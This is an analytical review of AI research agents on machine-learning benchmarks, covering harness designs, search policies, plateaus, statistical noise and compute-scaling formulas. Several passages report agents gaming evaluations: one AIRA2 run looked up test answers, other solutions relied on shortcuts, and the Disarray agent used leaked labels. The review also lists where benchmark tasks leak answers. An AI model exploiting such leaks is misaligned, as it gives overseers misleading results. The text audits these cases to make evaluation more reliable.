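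GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, another large open model, did much better with the coding session, which was the largest effect in the study. Even Gemma 4, a much smaller model, improved. The two versions performed almost the same with the preview releases of DeepSeek V4, but differed clearly with the final releases, which had received more training as coding agents. The researchers suggest that this training replaces work that harnesses used to do.

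Their result looks stronger than the 5.5 points in AIRA2, but the comparisons differ. AIRA2's single-response operators built on earlier candidates and their logs, whereas each chat attempt started from scratch. AIRA2's earliest result also came after 24 GPU-hours, while the chat attempts had at most six. If running code mainly saves time, it should help most in short runs. Brilliantov and colleagues did not give the chat version 24 hours, so it is unclear how much of the gap it would have closed.

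### Four search policies with the same coding agent

Next, the researchers joined coding sessions of up to six hours into 24-hour searches. Each session left a program and a written description of its design, which the next session could study. Four policies decided where a session would start:

- Chain continues from the most recent candidate.
- Greedy continues from the candidate with the best validation score.
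- UCB1 balances good scores against neglected candidates.
- Best-of-K starts from nothing every time.

UCB1 picks the candidate v with the highest value of

r(v) + 0.75 √( ln(M + 1) / (m(v) + 1) )

where M is the number of candidates so far and m(v) is the number made directly from v. To get r(v), the harness takes the best validation score among v and its descendants and ranks it on a scale from 0 to 1. Using ranks means that one constant works for every competition. Using the best descendant means that a candidate gets credit for whatever it eventually led to, whereas AIRA-dojo's tree search averages over good and bad descendants.

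The table gives the average percentile rank of the solution each method submitted and of its best solution in hindsight. It includes Malena, a single session that lasts the full 24 hours.

| Method | Submitted | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 |
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 |

No policy was significantly better than another in percentile rank or medal rate. Best-of-K submitted the weakest solutions, but its best candidates were as good as the other policies', so the weakness was in choosing which candidate to submit.

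The search policy has little opportunity to affect the results in this experiment. Only four full-length sessions fit into 24 hours, or somewhat more when sessions end early, so each policy makes only a few choices. A coding agent that reads an account of earlier work can also abandon a weak design on its own, whatever starting point the policy selects. The result therefore supports a simple policy for long coding sessions, but it is weaker evidence about systems that choose among hundreds of small changes.

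### One session for the whole run

Malena drops the search policy. Whenever the backbone model ends its turn early, the harness prompts it to continue and reports the time left. The harness also provides tools for registering submissions, checking the hardware and running several jobs in the background.

Malena won medals in 59.4% of runs, significantly more than each of the four search policies, with leads of 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points. Its percentile rank was significantly higher than that of only two policies, chain and best-of-K. The candidates that proved best in hindsight were hardly better than those from independent attempts, so most of Malena's advantage came from choosing well among its candidates.

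Brilliantov and colleagues then tried to improve Malena on 14 tasks of intermediate difficulty. Running three sessions in parallel produced better candidates by percentile rank, but the submitted medal rate went from 55.7% to 52.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Even with the best candidate chosen in hindsight, the medal rate stayed at about 60%. The three sessions shared one GPU, so the experiment tested more parallel work on the same hardware, and the sessions may have slowed each other down. Encouraging the backbone to delegate work to subagents didn't help either.

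One addition, automatic messages about the elapsed time sent at four points in the run, lowered the average percentile rank on the 29 tasks by 5.5 points. Giving the agent eight written guides to common engineering strategies, including one on switching to a different approach when progress stops, made no measurable difference on the 14 tasks.

A long session might stall because its history no longer fits into the backbone's prompt. To test this, the researchers cut GLM 5.2's limit from a million tokens to 64,000 on ten tasks. The harness then had to summarise the history 3 to 63 times per run. The average percentile rank fell from 77.1 to 73.5 and the medal rate from 57.5% to 50.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Losing detail may hurt somewhat, but the agent kept making progress after many summaries, and the normal token limit was far higher.

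### Malena against published harnesses

The researchers also compared Malena with four published harnesses, giving each the same backbone, hardware and 24 hours. MLEvolve runs a tree search over complete programs, Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and tests each in a separate workspace, ScienceFlow runs parallel workers, and AiScientist uses shared files. The researchers used 30 tasks and repaired four whose files had leaked answers or omitted necessary data. The table gives the average percentile ranks of the submitted solutions.

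| Harness | Gemma 4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 32.4 | 58.5 | 69.7 | 72.8 |
| Arbor | not run | 61.2 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| AiScientist | 33.0 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| MLEvolve | 42.9 | 42.5 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| ScienceFlow | not run | 50.0 | 47.6 | not run |

With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of runs, compared with 47.1% for the best published harness. With Kimi K3, Malena and Arbor both won medals in 60.0% of runs. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor was slightly ahead, but the difference was not significant. MLEvolve was clearly better with Gemma 4, so a hand-built search still helps a weak model.

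Part of Malena's lead over MLEvolve comes from how it selects which solution to submit. With GLM 5.2, its submitted solutions were 15.4 points better than MLEvolve's, but its best candidates in hindsight were only 6.7 points better. Its lead over Arbor was about 11 points on both measures, so that lead came from better candidates.

Malena is the researchers' own system, and they may understand its settings better than those of the other harnesses. They fixed bugs in the others and tested alternative settings for three of them. In one test, they made Arbor continue until time ran out instead of stopping after eight attempts in a row without an improvement. The medal rate was 50.0% with the normal rule and 43.8% with the longer search. There was no sign of a benefit from searching longer, but the confidence intervals are very wide, so a modest benefit remains possible.

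Another test shows that more reasoning per candidate can be a bad use of time. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at its highest reasoning setting, MLEvolve produced about 19 candidates per run on ten tasks and won no medals. At the medium setting, the model wrote about a fifth as much reasoning per call, MLEvolve produced about 63 candidates per run, and the medal rate rose to 25%. About 61% of candidates were broken at either setting, so the longer reasoning evidently didn't make the programs more reliable. The researchers did not report whether the working programs were better designed.

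The harnesses had equal time but spent different amounts on the language model. A Malena run with GLM 5.2 cost an estimated $12.12, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist, because Malena resends its growing history at every step. Hardware for a day cost $24 to $85, so the difference is a modest part of the total cost.

Malena also did well on NatureBench, a set of recent scientific problems where agents try to beat a published result. Agents had eight hours for each of 40 tasks and could check their real score at any time. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the published result on 21.7% of tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, Malena and AiScientist each beat it on about 27%. Unlike Kaggle competitions, these problems have no public collection of solutions to memorise, so Malena's results probably do not depend mainly on recalled code.

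### Why even the best candidates stop improving

On the 30 MLE-bench tasks, the oracle curves rose quickly, flattened after about five to ten hours, and then improved mostly in occasional jumps. Selection error can't explain the flattening of an oracle curve, although misleading validation scores could still have led the agents to pursue the wrong designs.

The run records contain a plausible reason. In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails, Malena settled on a design within the first 17 of 80 recorded versions. One network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a second stage looked up the most similar known whales. The other 63 versions changed parts of this design, for example by using a different image model, larger images or a new threshold for unknown whales. In another competition, to find the words that express a tweet's sentiment,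 a further round of training raised the validation score from 0.7199 to 0.7212. Such changes can decide a medal in a close field, but they barely change an average percentile rank.

Late in a run, the agent still explores as well as refines. Brilliantov and colleagues labelled the techniques in each version and found that Malena kept trying ones that few other runs had used, even as it shifted towards combining models and adjusting their outputs. The score may jump when one of these rarer techniques works. The pattern also fits the 1/K model from the start of this section, in which new records become rare even though the ideas are as good as before.

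Where the curves flatten depends strongly on the backbone. Malena's best candidates averaged 35.7 with Gemma 4, 63.2 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 71.6 with GLM 5.2 and 75.5 with Kimi K3. The tasks, hardware and 24-hour time limit were the same, so neither the hardware nor a ceiling in the tasks can by itself account for where the weaker models stopped.

Limited hardware may still have contributed. In one AiScientist run, on detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina, each model took about 130 minutes to train, so a single GPU could train only about 11 in a day. The agent had trained eight, and their predictions were so similar that combining them raised the score only from 0.924 to 0.929. It then planned to reweight the existing models and avoid a broad rewrite. With more GPUs, it might have tried something different at less risk.

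### Whether building on earlier solutions helps

AIRA2's workers did much better when they shared a population than when each attempt started from scratch, while the later study found small differences between search policies. Much of the gap between these results disappears at equal compute. After 24 GPU-hours, sharing added 5.2 percentile points in AIRA2, which is within the confidence interval for UCB1's 2.7-point lead over best-of-K.

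AIRA2's advantage from sharing grew to 10.8 points after 72 hours on eight GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Brilliantov and colleagues ran no searches that large. In the 1/K model, each additional independent attempt is less likely to set a record, so learning from earlier work should become more valuable in larger searches. A 24-hour search on one GPU may be too short for the difference to show.

The systems also differ in other ways. AIRA2 used Gemini 3.0, an older backbone, and scored every candidate on the same hidden data. The later study used stronger coding sessions, and each attempt depended less on inherited code because it could run for hours and correct its own mistakes. Stronger backbones also seem to make better use of their own earlier work. Malena beat best-of-K by 4.5 to 9.4 percentile points with Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed no clear difference from it with DeepSeek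 V4 Flash, and trailed it by 4.0 points with Gemma 4.

The flattening after five to ten hours is also consistent with AIRA2's improvement over three days. With one GPU, AIRA2 rose from 56.8 after 24 hours to 63.5 after 72, while the solutions that Malena, a newer agent, submitted after one day averaged 69.3 on almost the same tasks. AIRA2 was still improving at scores below Malena's, where better solutions are presumably easier to find.

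### Diversity of ideas

If agents stall because they keep refining one design, more varied ideas might help. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) tested this on MLE-bench. Across about 11,000 runs, agents whose initial choices of model were more varied performed better. When the researchers changed the prompts to make the ideas less varied, performance fell.

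The second experiment is better evidence than the correlation, because strong agents might have varied ideas for unrelated reasons. But a prompt that discourages variety could also make the ideas worse in other ways.

Varied first attempts also protect against implementation failures. Suppose an agent can get any type of model to work 60% of the time. If it drafts three programs of the same type, and any problem that breaks one breaks them all, its chance of a working solution is still 60%. With three unrelated types that fail independently, the chance is about 94%. AIRA-dojo's new operators encourage variety by showing the backbone what it has already tried from the same parent, which may explain part of their 5.7-point gain.

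Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) found no such link in *FML-bench*. Their benchmark has 18 research tasks on subjects such as privacy, fairness and continual learning, and each task starts from a working program. They ran six agents with GPT-5.4 three times per task and allowed 100 experiments per run. All the agents used the same code editor and test environment, so differences in their results should reflect their strategies.

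To measure variety, the researchers used a model that represents each version of the program as a list of numbers, with similar programs close together. They counted how many separate clusters the versions formed, how far the agent moved from the starting program, and how many directions it explored. The last measure is

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the versions along direction i. If all the changes lie along one direction, D is 1. If they spread equally over ten directions, D is 10.

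Agents did better when they moved far from the starting program in a few directions. The number of clusters, the amount of text generated and the running time were not significantly associated with the final result. OpenEvolve, an evolutionary agent, formed the most clusters but stayed closest to the starting program and finished in the middle of the ranking.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues looked at the first ideas for a new solution, where choosing the wrong type of model can spoil the whole run, while Zou and colleagues looked at every version of a program that already worked. Both results would make sense if variety helps an agent find a good starting point and concentrated effort helps it improve from there. OpenEvolve's results suggest that an agent can also have varied ideas that are all minor changes.

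An original idea also has to be practical. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which examined how research agents form proposals before any code exists, reports that the most feasible proposals it measured came from the idea-generating stages of complete AI research systems, run by themselves. With GPT-5.4, the proposals from one of these systems, The AI Scientist, were also the least original. Agents that prefer ideas they are sure they can carry out may therefore miss the ones that would end a plateau.

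### When a broader search pays off

FML-bench also compared search strategies. The AI Scientist v2, which runs a four-stage tree search and keeps a journal of its results, did best, with an average improvement equal to 19.3% of the range between the worst and best possible scores. Autoresearch, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score improves, reached 19.2%. An agent based on AIRA-dojo's tree search came last, although tree search had the highest medal rate in AIRA-dojo's own tests with DeepSeek R1.

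The two leading agents, Autoresearch and The AI Scientist v2, were level after 100 experiments. Autoresearch made most of its gains early, whereas The AI Scientist v2, which uses tree search, started slowly and made more of its gains in the second half. A shorter test would probably have favoured Autoresearch, and a longer one might have favoured The AI Scientist v2.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the right strategy depends on how often a small change helps. A greedy agent improves quickly when many changes bring gains, but it gets stuck when most fail, and an agent that develops several designs then has a better chance. They built an agent that begins greedily and explores several branches once progress stops, and it outperformed all six other agents. The team had the idea after seeing results on the same benchmark, so the approach needs to be tested on new tasks.

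Their finding that early progress predicts a good final result calls for some caution. One of their measures is the best-so-far validation score averaged over the whole run, including the final score. This average would correlate with the outcome even if early progress had no effect on what came later.

### Skills carried over from other tasks

*HASTE* (June 2026) reports a much larger gain. Carrying skills over between tasks raised the medal rate from 40.9% to 77.3%, which would correspond to an increase from 9 to 17 medals on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite. The agent at 40.9% was evidently far from what was possible on these tasks, and much of what it lacked was knowledge it could have learned from other tasks.

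The gain doesn't show that a longer search on one task would have found the same solutions. The skills came from work on other tasks, so any comparison should include the compute used for that work. A fairer test would give the agent without skills the same total compute to spend on the new task. It would also compare the two agents' anytime curves, because final medal rates can't show whether skills bring the agent to its usual plateau sooner or raise the plateau.

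The one-sentence hints in AutoResearchExam suggest that a long search within one task can also produce useful knowledge, but slowly. The source of the advice also seems to matter, since the eight general guides that Brilliantov and colleagues wrote for Malena had no measurable benefit. Skills learned on Kaggle competitions may help on other competitions because many of them reward the same few techniques, but may help less on research problems that have little in common.

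## Ceilings and noise in the benchmark itself

An average over many competitions can flatten while the agent is still improving on some of them. Once an agent ranks first in a competition, further work on that competition can't raise the average. Random differences between runs can also hide a small gain or make it look as if there was one when there wasn't.

### The 30 curves behind AIRA2's average

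Hambardzumyan and colleagues published AIRA2's average percentile rank on each of its 30 tasks after 3, 12, 24 and 72 hours. With Gemini 3.0, AIRA2 ranked first on diagnosing plant diseases from photographs (plant-pathology-2021) from hour 3 onwards. Its percentile rank rose from 54 to 89 on rating pet photos and from 39 to 86 on labelling museum artworks. It stayed near 8 on detecting toxic comments (jigsaw-unintended-bias), near 12 on predicting the decline of lung function, and near 38 on New York taxi fares.

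A rule sorts the tasks into three groups using only results from the first 24 hours. A task is finished if its average is at least 95 at hour 24. It is stuck if its average is below 50 at hour 24 and less than five points higher than at hour 3. All other tasks are rising.

| Group | Tasks | Share | Hour 3 | Hour 24 | Hour 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 13 | 43% | 86.6 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
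| Rising | 11 | 37% | 49.9 | 68.1 | 78.5 |
| Stuck | 6 | 20% | 20.4 | 20.4 | 21.4 |
| All | 30 | 100% | 59.9 | 71.7 | 75.8 |

The rising tasks gained 10.4 points between hours 24 and 72 and accounted for 93% of the total improvement. Because scores on the other 19 tasks barely changed, the overall average rose by only about four points.

The finished tasks also explain why the average slowed down. The average gained 3.9 points per doubling of time before hour 24 and 2.6 after. The rising tasks did not slow down, gaining 6.1 points per doubling before hour 24 and 6.6 after, while the finished tasks went from 3.9 to almost none. Eleven tasks are a small sample, and the rule leaves out the tasks that rose fastest, since those had already finished by hour 24. But the group averages give no sign that the search itself was running out of improvements.

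Brilliantov and colleagues found a similar ceiling when they grouped their 30 tasks by difficulty. On the five easiest tasks, all four plotted harnesses scored close to the maximum after 24 hours. Malena's lead was largest on a group of seven harder tasks, where scores still had room to differ.

### Which tasks moved with a stronger backbone

With Gemini 3.1, AIRA2 had finished 20 tasks by hour 24, while scores were still rising on five others and stuck on another five. It finished many of the tasks on which scores were still rising with Gemini 3.0. For example, the 24-hour average for predicting magnetic interactions between atoms rose from 63 to 99.

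Only one of the six stuck tasks changed much. The 24-hour average for locating a smartphone from its satellite signals rose from 5 to 37, because one of the three runs ranked first while the other two stayed near the bottom. The 72-hour results for the other five tasks (the three above, fashion recommendations and classifying harmful brain activity) changed by less than five points in either direction.

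These five tasks leave the average little room to rise. After 72 hours it was 17 points short of 100, and the five tasks accounted for 12.6 of those points, so even ranking first on all 25 other tasks would have raised AIRA2's average to only about 87. The rise from 81.5 at hour 24 to 83.1 at hour 72 is therefore weak evidence that the agent could no longer find better solutions.

The tasks on which AIRA2's curves are flat are probably solvable, however. Brilliantov and colleagues put fashion recommendations in the second-easiest of their four difficulty groups. Their 14-task subset excludes tasks that Gemma 4 had already solved and tasks that Kimi K3 could not solve. It includes the toxic-comment, lung-function and taxi-fare tasks, which implies that Kimi K3 solved them. The flat curves more likely reflect a limitation of the agent or its setup than a limit of the tasks.

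### How the measures flatten

Many competition metrics have a best possible value. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* lists that value for several MLE-bench tasks, along with the score of a submission that does nothing useful. On one task, a gold medal requires an area under the curve of 0.998, which is 99.6% of the way from guessing (0.5) to a perfect score (1).

Percentile rank also has a ceiling, and each point requires a larger improvement in skill near the top. Suppose the entrants' skill is normally distributed, and an agent improves by half a standard deviation each time its running time doubles.

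| Doublings of time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank | 50 | 69 | 84 | 93 | 98 | 99.4 |
| Gain from the last doubling | – | 19 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The agent improves at a constant rate, but its percentile curve flattens.

Chan and colleagues warn that the top and median leaderboard scores differ very little on three tasks in MLE-bench Lite. On these tasks, a tiny gain in accuracy or a bit of luck can move an agent past half the leaderboard.

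Medal rates can keep rising while the average percentile barely changes. Between hours 24 and 72, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 gained only 1.6 percentile points, but its gold medals increased from 37 to 47 out of 90 runs. Near the top of a leaderboard, a gain of one or two points can earn gold. The choice of measure can also change which agent looks better. After 24 hours, CobraAgent had won medals in 78.9% of runs and AIRA2 in 72.2%, but AIRA2's average percentile was 8.8 points higher and it had won gold more than twice as often.

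Percentile rank also has a floor. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia et al. (2026) tested AIDE and two other agents on medical-imaging challenges, using GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile. An agent could improve a great deal on such a task and still not outrank anyone, so its percentile curve would stay flat at zero.

### How much three runs can show

Chan and colleagues recommend at least three runs per task, and many studies do no more than that. With so few runs, a single result can noticeably change the overall medal rate. Ko and colleagues, for example, ran 17 tasks three times each, so one more medal would raise their rate by about two percentage points.

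AIRA2's published standard errors are between 3 and 4.5 points for percentile rank and mostly around 5 points for medal rates. Its percentile gains after the first day (4.2 points with Gemini 3.0 and 1.6 with Gemini 3.1) could therefore be noise.

But these standard errors are too large for this comparison. The published errors for medal rates match the formula

√( p(1 − p) / (n − 1) )

where p is the medal rate and n is the number of runs. With p = 0.611 and n = 90, it gives 5.2 points. The formula treats all 90 runs as random draws from one pool, so much of the error comes from some tasks being harder than others. That variation cancels out when researchers compare the same tasks at two different times.

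Based on the per-task tables, the average gain per task between hours 24 and 72 was 4.1 points with Gemini 3.0 (standard error 1.1) and 1.5 points with Gemini 3.1 (standard error 0.5). Both gains are about three times their standard error or more, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Comparisons between separate experiments are less precise. AIRA2's published range for each task appears to run from the lowest of the three results to the highest, so the middle result can be calculated from the average. Based on these results, variation between runs gives the 30-task average a standard error of about 1.4 points. The interval that Brilliantov and colleagues report for Malena, which also holds the set of tasks fixed, implies nearly the same standard error.

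The difference between two versions then has a standard error of about two points, so differences below roughly four points could be chance. These include AIRA2's 2.3-point advantage from multi-step operators after 72 hours and the half-point difference between four and eight GPUs. The 19.7-point advantage from AIRA2's scoring protocol is far above that threshold.

One task, outlining organs in abdominal scans, accounts for more than half of the noise in the 72-hour average. The three 72-hour runs with Gemini 3.0 reached about the 5th, 6th and 89th percentiles on it.

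Reducing the noise takes a lot of compute. To detect a two-point difference reliably, researchers would need at least 12 runs per task. If each run uses eight GPUs for 72 hours, that is about 207,000 GPU-hours for each version of the agent, compared with about 52,000 for three runs per task.

Standard errors published by different teams may also measure different things. In AIRA2's comparison, the standard error for MARS+ is only 0.2, which probably describes the spread between three passes through the whole benchmark, as is the convention on the MLE-bench leaderboard. Three passes can agree by luck. For example, the leaderboard lists an error of 0.00 for one agent on Lite because it won 20 out of 22 medals in every pass.

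### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Chan and colleagues list known problems in 11 of the 75 competitions. They have postponed fixing them until a second version of the benchmark, because changing the tasks now would invalidate the scores already on the leaderboard.

Four of the 11 reveal answers to the agent:

- In the smartphone task, the test folder contains a log from the reference receiver that supplied the true positions.
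- In a task on recognising gestures, the test files still contain their labels.
- In a task on finding structures in kidney images, the test folder includes the outlines that entrants have to draw.
- In a task on predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, a field with the giver's username reveals the outcome.

Another fault makes the task on magnetic interactions harder, because MLE-bench leaves out the atoms' positions for the test molecules. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four faults, this one and the first three leaks.

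These faults could distort individual curves. In AIRA2's results, one run on the smartphone task with Gemini 3.1 jumped from near the bottom to first place, and all three runs on the gesture task ranked first within three hours. An agent that found the leaked files would produce these results. The smartphone run alone raised the overall average by about a point.

The evidence is circumstantial, and AIRA2 may have used repaired tasks. Its best solution to the magnetic interactions task was developed from a neural network that works from atoms' positions, so its copy of the task probably included those positions. Reading the winning programs would settle the question.

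### Recalling a solution instead of finding one

Every MLE-bench task comes from a public competition, and many winning solutions are online, so a backbone model may have seen them in training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that a longer search could then simply give the model more chances to recall one.

Suppose each new attempt has a 2% chance of reproducing a winning design from memory. The chance that at least one attempt does so is 18% after ten attempts and 87% after a hundred. The agent's score would rise with extra compute, but the same compute might help little on a new problem.

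Brilliantov and colleagues looked for copied code in Malena's programs. They collected 1,350 public human solutions to their 30 tasks and used Dolos, a plagiarism detector, to measure how much code these shared with Malena's programs. They also compared the human solutions with each other, and flagged a pair containing a Malena program only if it had both more overall overlap and a longer matching passage than 95% of the human pairs. None of the 924,750 pairs of a Malena program and a human solution was flagged. A second test, which compared numerical representations of the code, also found no unusually close matches.

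This is good evidence against copying, but a backbone can memorise the idea behind a winning solution and write new code for it. Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that a backbone with memorised solutions should do almost as well in one chat reply as in a full coding session, but the backbone did much worse in one reply. This doesn't rule out memorised ideas either, since the agent still has to turn an idea into working code, which is easier when it can test the code.

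A stronger test would use competitions that ended after the backbone's training data was collected. If agents levelled off much earlier on those, recall would be a likely reason for the continued gains on older tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also suggest letting agents read all the published solutions and requiring them to improve on the best one.

### Auditing the results on AIRS-Bench

Extra search can also find shortcuts, like those that Hambardzumyan and colleagues identified in AIRA2's solutions to AIRS-Bench. Only six of the 11 results that beat the published best were free of shortcuts.

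In its best runs on the clean tasks, AIRA2 reduced the error in predicting four molecular properties by 8% to 29%, and in forecasting demand for shared rides by 10%. Its accuracy on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, was 6% higher than the published best. The agent mostly combined known methods, for example by averaging several neural networks.

The concerns about the other five tasks varied in severity. On the financial questions, only the run that looked up the test answers beat the published best, and the other three runs averaged 0.56. The two milder cases were sentence-comparison tasks. No answers leaked, but the agent chose models that other researchers had already trained for a very similar purpose, and most of the performance came from that earlier training.

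The count of 11 also uses the best run for each task. On one of the clean molecular properties, three of four runs beat the published error of 5.83, but the fourth raised the average error to 6.83. On ride demand, only one of three runs beat the published result.

### How much room is left on MLE-bench

In April 2026, Disarray, an agent that uses several models, led the official leaderboard with a medal rate of 77.8%. Its developers acknowledge that it used leaked test labels. The best entries without known leakage, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both reached 61.3%. The four known leaks affect only 5% of the competitions, so they can't account for the whole 16-point difference.

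Several later results are not on that leaderboard. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) reports a medal rate of 64.9% for its agent, Iris, after 12 hours. AIBuildAI, which uses the same backbone, reached 63.1% in 24 hours. Their gold-medal rates differed much more, at 39.1% for Iris and 25.8% for AIBuildAI. Li and colleagues' 78.2%, from October 2026, is higher than any entry on the leaderboard. *Praxist* (2026) warns against comparing a team's own results with the leaderboard because the conditions differ, so small differences between these figures mean little.

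At a medal rate of 78%, an agent has about 16 competitions' worth of medals left to win, mostly on the harder tasks. Iris won medals in 80.3% of runs on low-complexity competitions, 64.0% on medium ones and 44.4% on high ones. Disarray had already reached 90.9% on the low-complexity tasks, so a strong agent's curve on MLE-bench Lite may flatten because few medals are left.

*ScienceFlow* (2026) gives a rough idea of when an agent wins its medals. Across three runs per task, its agent won at least one medal on 54 of the 75 tasks, 35 of them within four hours and the other 19 later. It won gold on only 22 tasks, so it could still turn silver or bronze into gold on the other 32 tasks where it medaled without changing its overall medal rate.

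## Formulas that predict the return on more compute

If an agent's performance follows a smooth curve as compute increases, a team can fit a formula to small runs and use it to estimate how much a longer run or more GPUs would add. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted such a formula to AIRA2, and at least two other groups published fitted curves for agents in 2026. All the curves show diminishing returns, but they differ in whether they have a ceiling and how high it is.

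### AIRA2's formula

For N workers running for t hours, the formula gives the average percentile rank as

P = 100 g / (g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

The quantity g measures total search effort. It is zero if there are no workers or no time, and it grows without limit as either increases. The percentile is 100g/(g + 1), so g = 1 gives 50, g = 3 gives 75 and g = 9 gives 90.

The first factor grows logarithmically with time, so each doubling of a long run adds the same amount to it. The parameter γ sets how early in the run this pattern begins, and β does the same for the number of workers. A larger α makes the whole curve approach 100 faster.

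Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose this form so that the score starts at zero, the score approaches 100 as either workers or time increase, and extra workers help less once a run is already long. They fitted it to the Gemini 3.0 runs with one, two, four and eight workers and got α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. The fit accounts for 98% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.98).

The logarithms must be base 10 to reproduce the published results. For eight workers after 24 hours, the two factors are log(64.1) = 1.807 and log(39.8) = 1.600. Multiplying them by 0.973 gives g = 2.81, and P is 2.81/3.81, or 73.8%. With natural logarithms, the formula would give about 89 for eight workers after three hours, but AIRA2 scored 59.9 at that point.

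| Workers | 3 h, formula | 3 h, observed | 24 h, formula | 24 h, observed | 72 h, formula | 72 h, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

The formula is never off by more than about two points here, but it was fitted to these runs, and a high R² is easy to get when scores climb steeply and then flatten. All the points on a curve also come from the same set of runs, so the three parameters are effectively fitted to four curves.

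### How long it would take to reach 90

According to the formula, eight workers with Gemini 3.0 would reach the 80th percentile after about six days, the 85th after 69 days, and the 90th after about 229,000 hours, or 26 years.

The jump is so large because g grows with the logarithm of time. Going from 78 to 90 requires raising g from 3.5 to 9, which with eight workers means raising the time factor from 2.3 to 5.8. Each increase of 1 in a base-10 logarithm requires ten times as much time, so the run has to be about 3,200 times as long as the 72-hour one. So even though the formula has no ceiling below 100, it implies a practical plateau for a fixed number of workers.

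The same formula predicts that increasing the number of workers to 226 would cut the compute needed to reach the 90th percentile from 1.8 million GPU-hours to 95,000, and the search would take about 17 days. This is an extreme extrapolation, because the largest configuration in the fit had only eight workers.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a team has C GPU-hours, so that N × t = C. Hambardzumyan and colleagues derive the best number of workers as follows:

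1. P rises whenever g rises, and α only multiplies g, so the task is to maximise log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1).
2. Let x = βN and y = γt. Their product is βγC, which is the same for every split.
3. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives (1 + 1/x) log(1 + x) = (1 + 1/y) log(1 + y).
4. The expression (1 + 1/z) log(1 + z) always increases with z, so the two sides are equal only when x = y.
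5. Then βN = γC/N, and therefore N* = √(γC/β) and t* = √(βC/γ).

Doubling the budget means using about 1.4 times as many workers and running them about 1.4 times as long. With 192 GPU-hours, the Gemini 3.0 values give about 10 workers, and the values for Gemini 3.1, which has its own α and γ, give about 4.

| Split of 192 GPU-hours | Formula, Gemini 3.0 | Formula, Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 worker for 192 hours | 66.9 | 80.2 |
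| 4 workers for 48 hours | 72.9 | 82.9 |
| 8 workers for 24 hours | 73.8 | 82.5 |
| 10 workers for 19.2 hours | 73.8 | 82.1 |
| 24 workers for 8 hours | 73.0 | 79.1 |

The best split beats eight workers by less than 0.1 points with Gemini 3.0 and by about 0.4 points with Gemini 3.1. Three runs per task are far too few to measure either difference. The formula is more useful for avoiding extremes, such as running a single worker for eight days.

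The square-root rule follows from the form of the equation for any positive values of α, β and γ, so the fit can't confirm that the best number of workers grows this way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the rule to the variety that extra workers bring to the search, and they limit the claim to AIRA2's design.

In the equation, adding workers can also make up for any shortage of time. With enough workers, the predicted score approaches 100 for any running time, even one too short for a single experiment to finish. But if a training run takes four hours, no number of workers could produce its result in one hour.

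### Whether more workers always help

The formula is least convincing for the increase from four workers to eight. It predicts that the extra four add 4.9 points after 3 hours, 4.1 after 24 and 3.6 after 72. The observed differences were 3.0, 0.6 and −0.5. The standard error for a difference between two versions is about two points, so the miss at 72 hours is about two standard errors. That is suggestive, and a saturated population would produce a miss in the same direction.

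This error affects the formula's advice on budgets. For 96 GPU-hours, the formula recommends seven workers and predicts that eight will do slightly better than four (70.2 against 69.7). In the actual runs, four workers did better than eight (71.2 against 68.8).

Results from other systems also count against a curve that always rises with N. In *AutoScientists*, the largest group of agents was never the best, and on one task, SPIKE-SARS2, the two smallest groups beat the default group of nine. When the same team of agents trained small language models on four GPUs instead of one, the time per experiment fell by a factor of only 2.18. A formula for such a system would need a term for coordination overhead, so that the predicted score could eventually fall as agents are added.

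### Carrying the formula over to a new backbone

A team that changes its backbone would like to avoid repeating every run. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that β depends on how AIRA2 shares work and should stay the same for any backbone, while α and γ depend on the model. To test this, they kept β at 4.854 and fitted α and γ to Gemini 3.1 runs with one and two workers, which gave α = 2.673 and γ = 0.481. They then predicted the results of the runs with eight workers, which they had left out of the fit.

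| Hours | Formula, 8 workers | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.4 | 71.7 |
| 12 | 78.0 | 79.8 |
| 24 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| 72 | 86.9 | 83.1 |

The 12-hour observation is the average of the published task results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 3.6 points over the whole held-out curve. They also report an R² of 0.92, which includes the one- and two-worker runs they used for fitting.

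A typical error of 3.6 points is respectable for a prediction from two workers to eight. The formula is less helpful for deciding how long to run, because it is more than nine points too low at hour 3 and almost four too high at hour 72. It predicts a gain of 24.5 points between those hours, but the actual gain was 11.4, so the real curve flattens much sooner than predicted.

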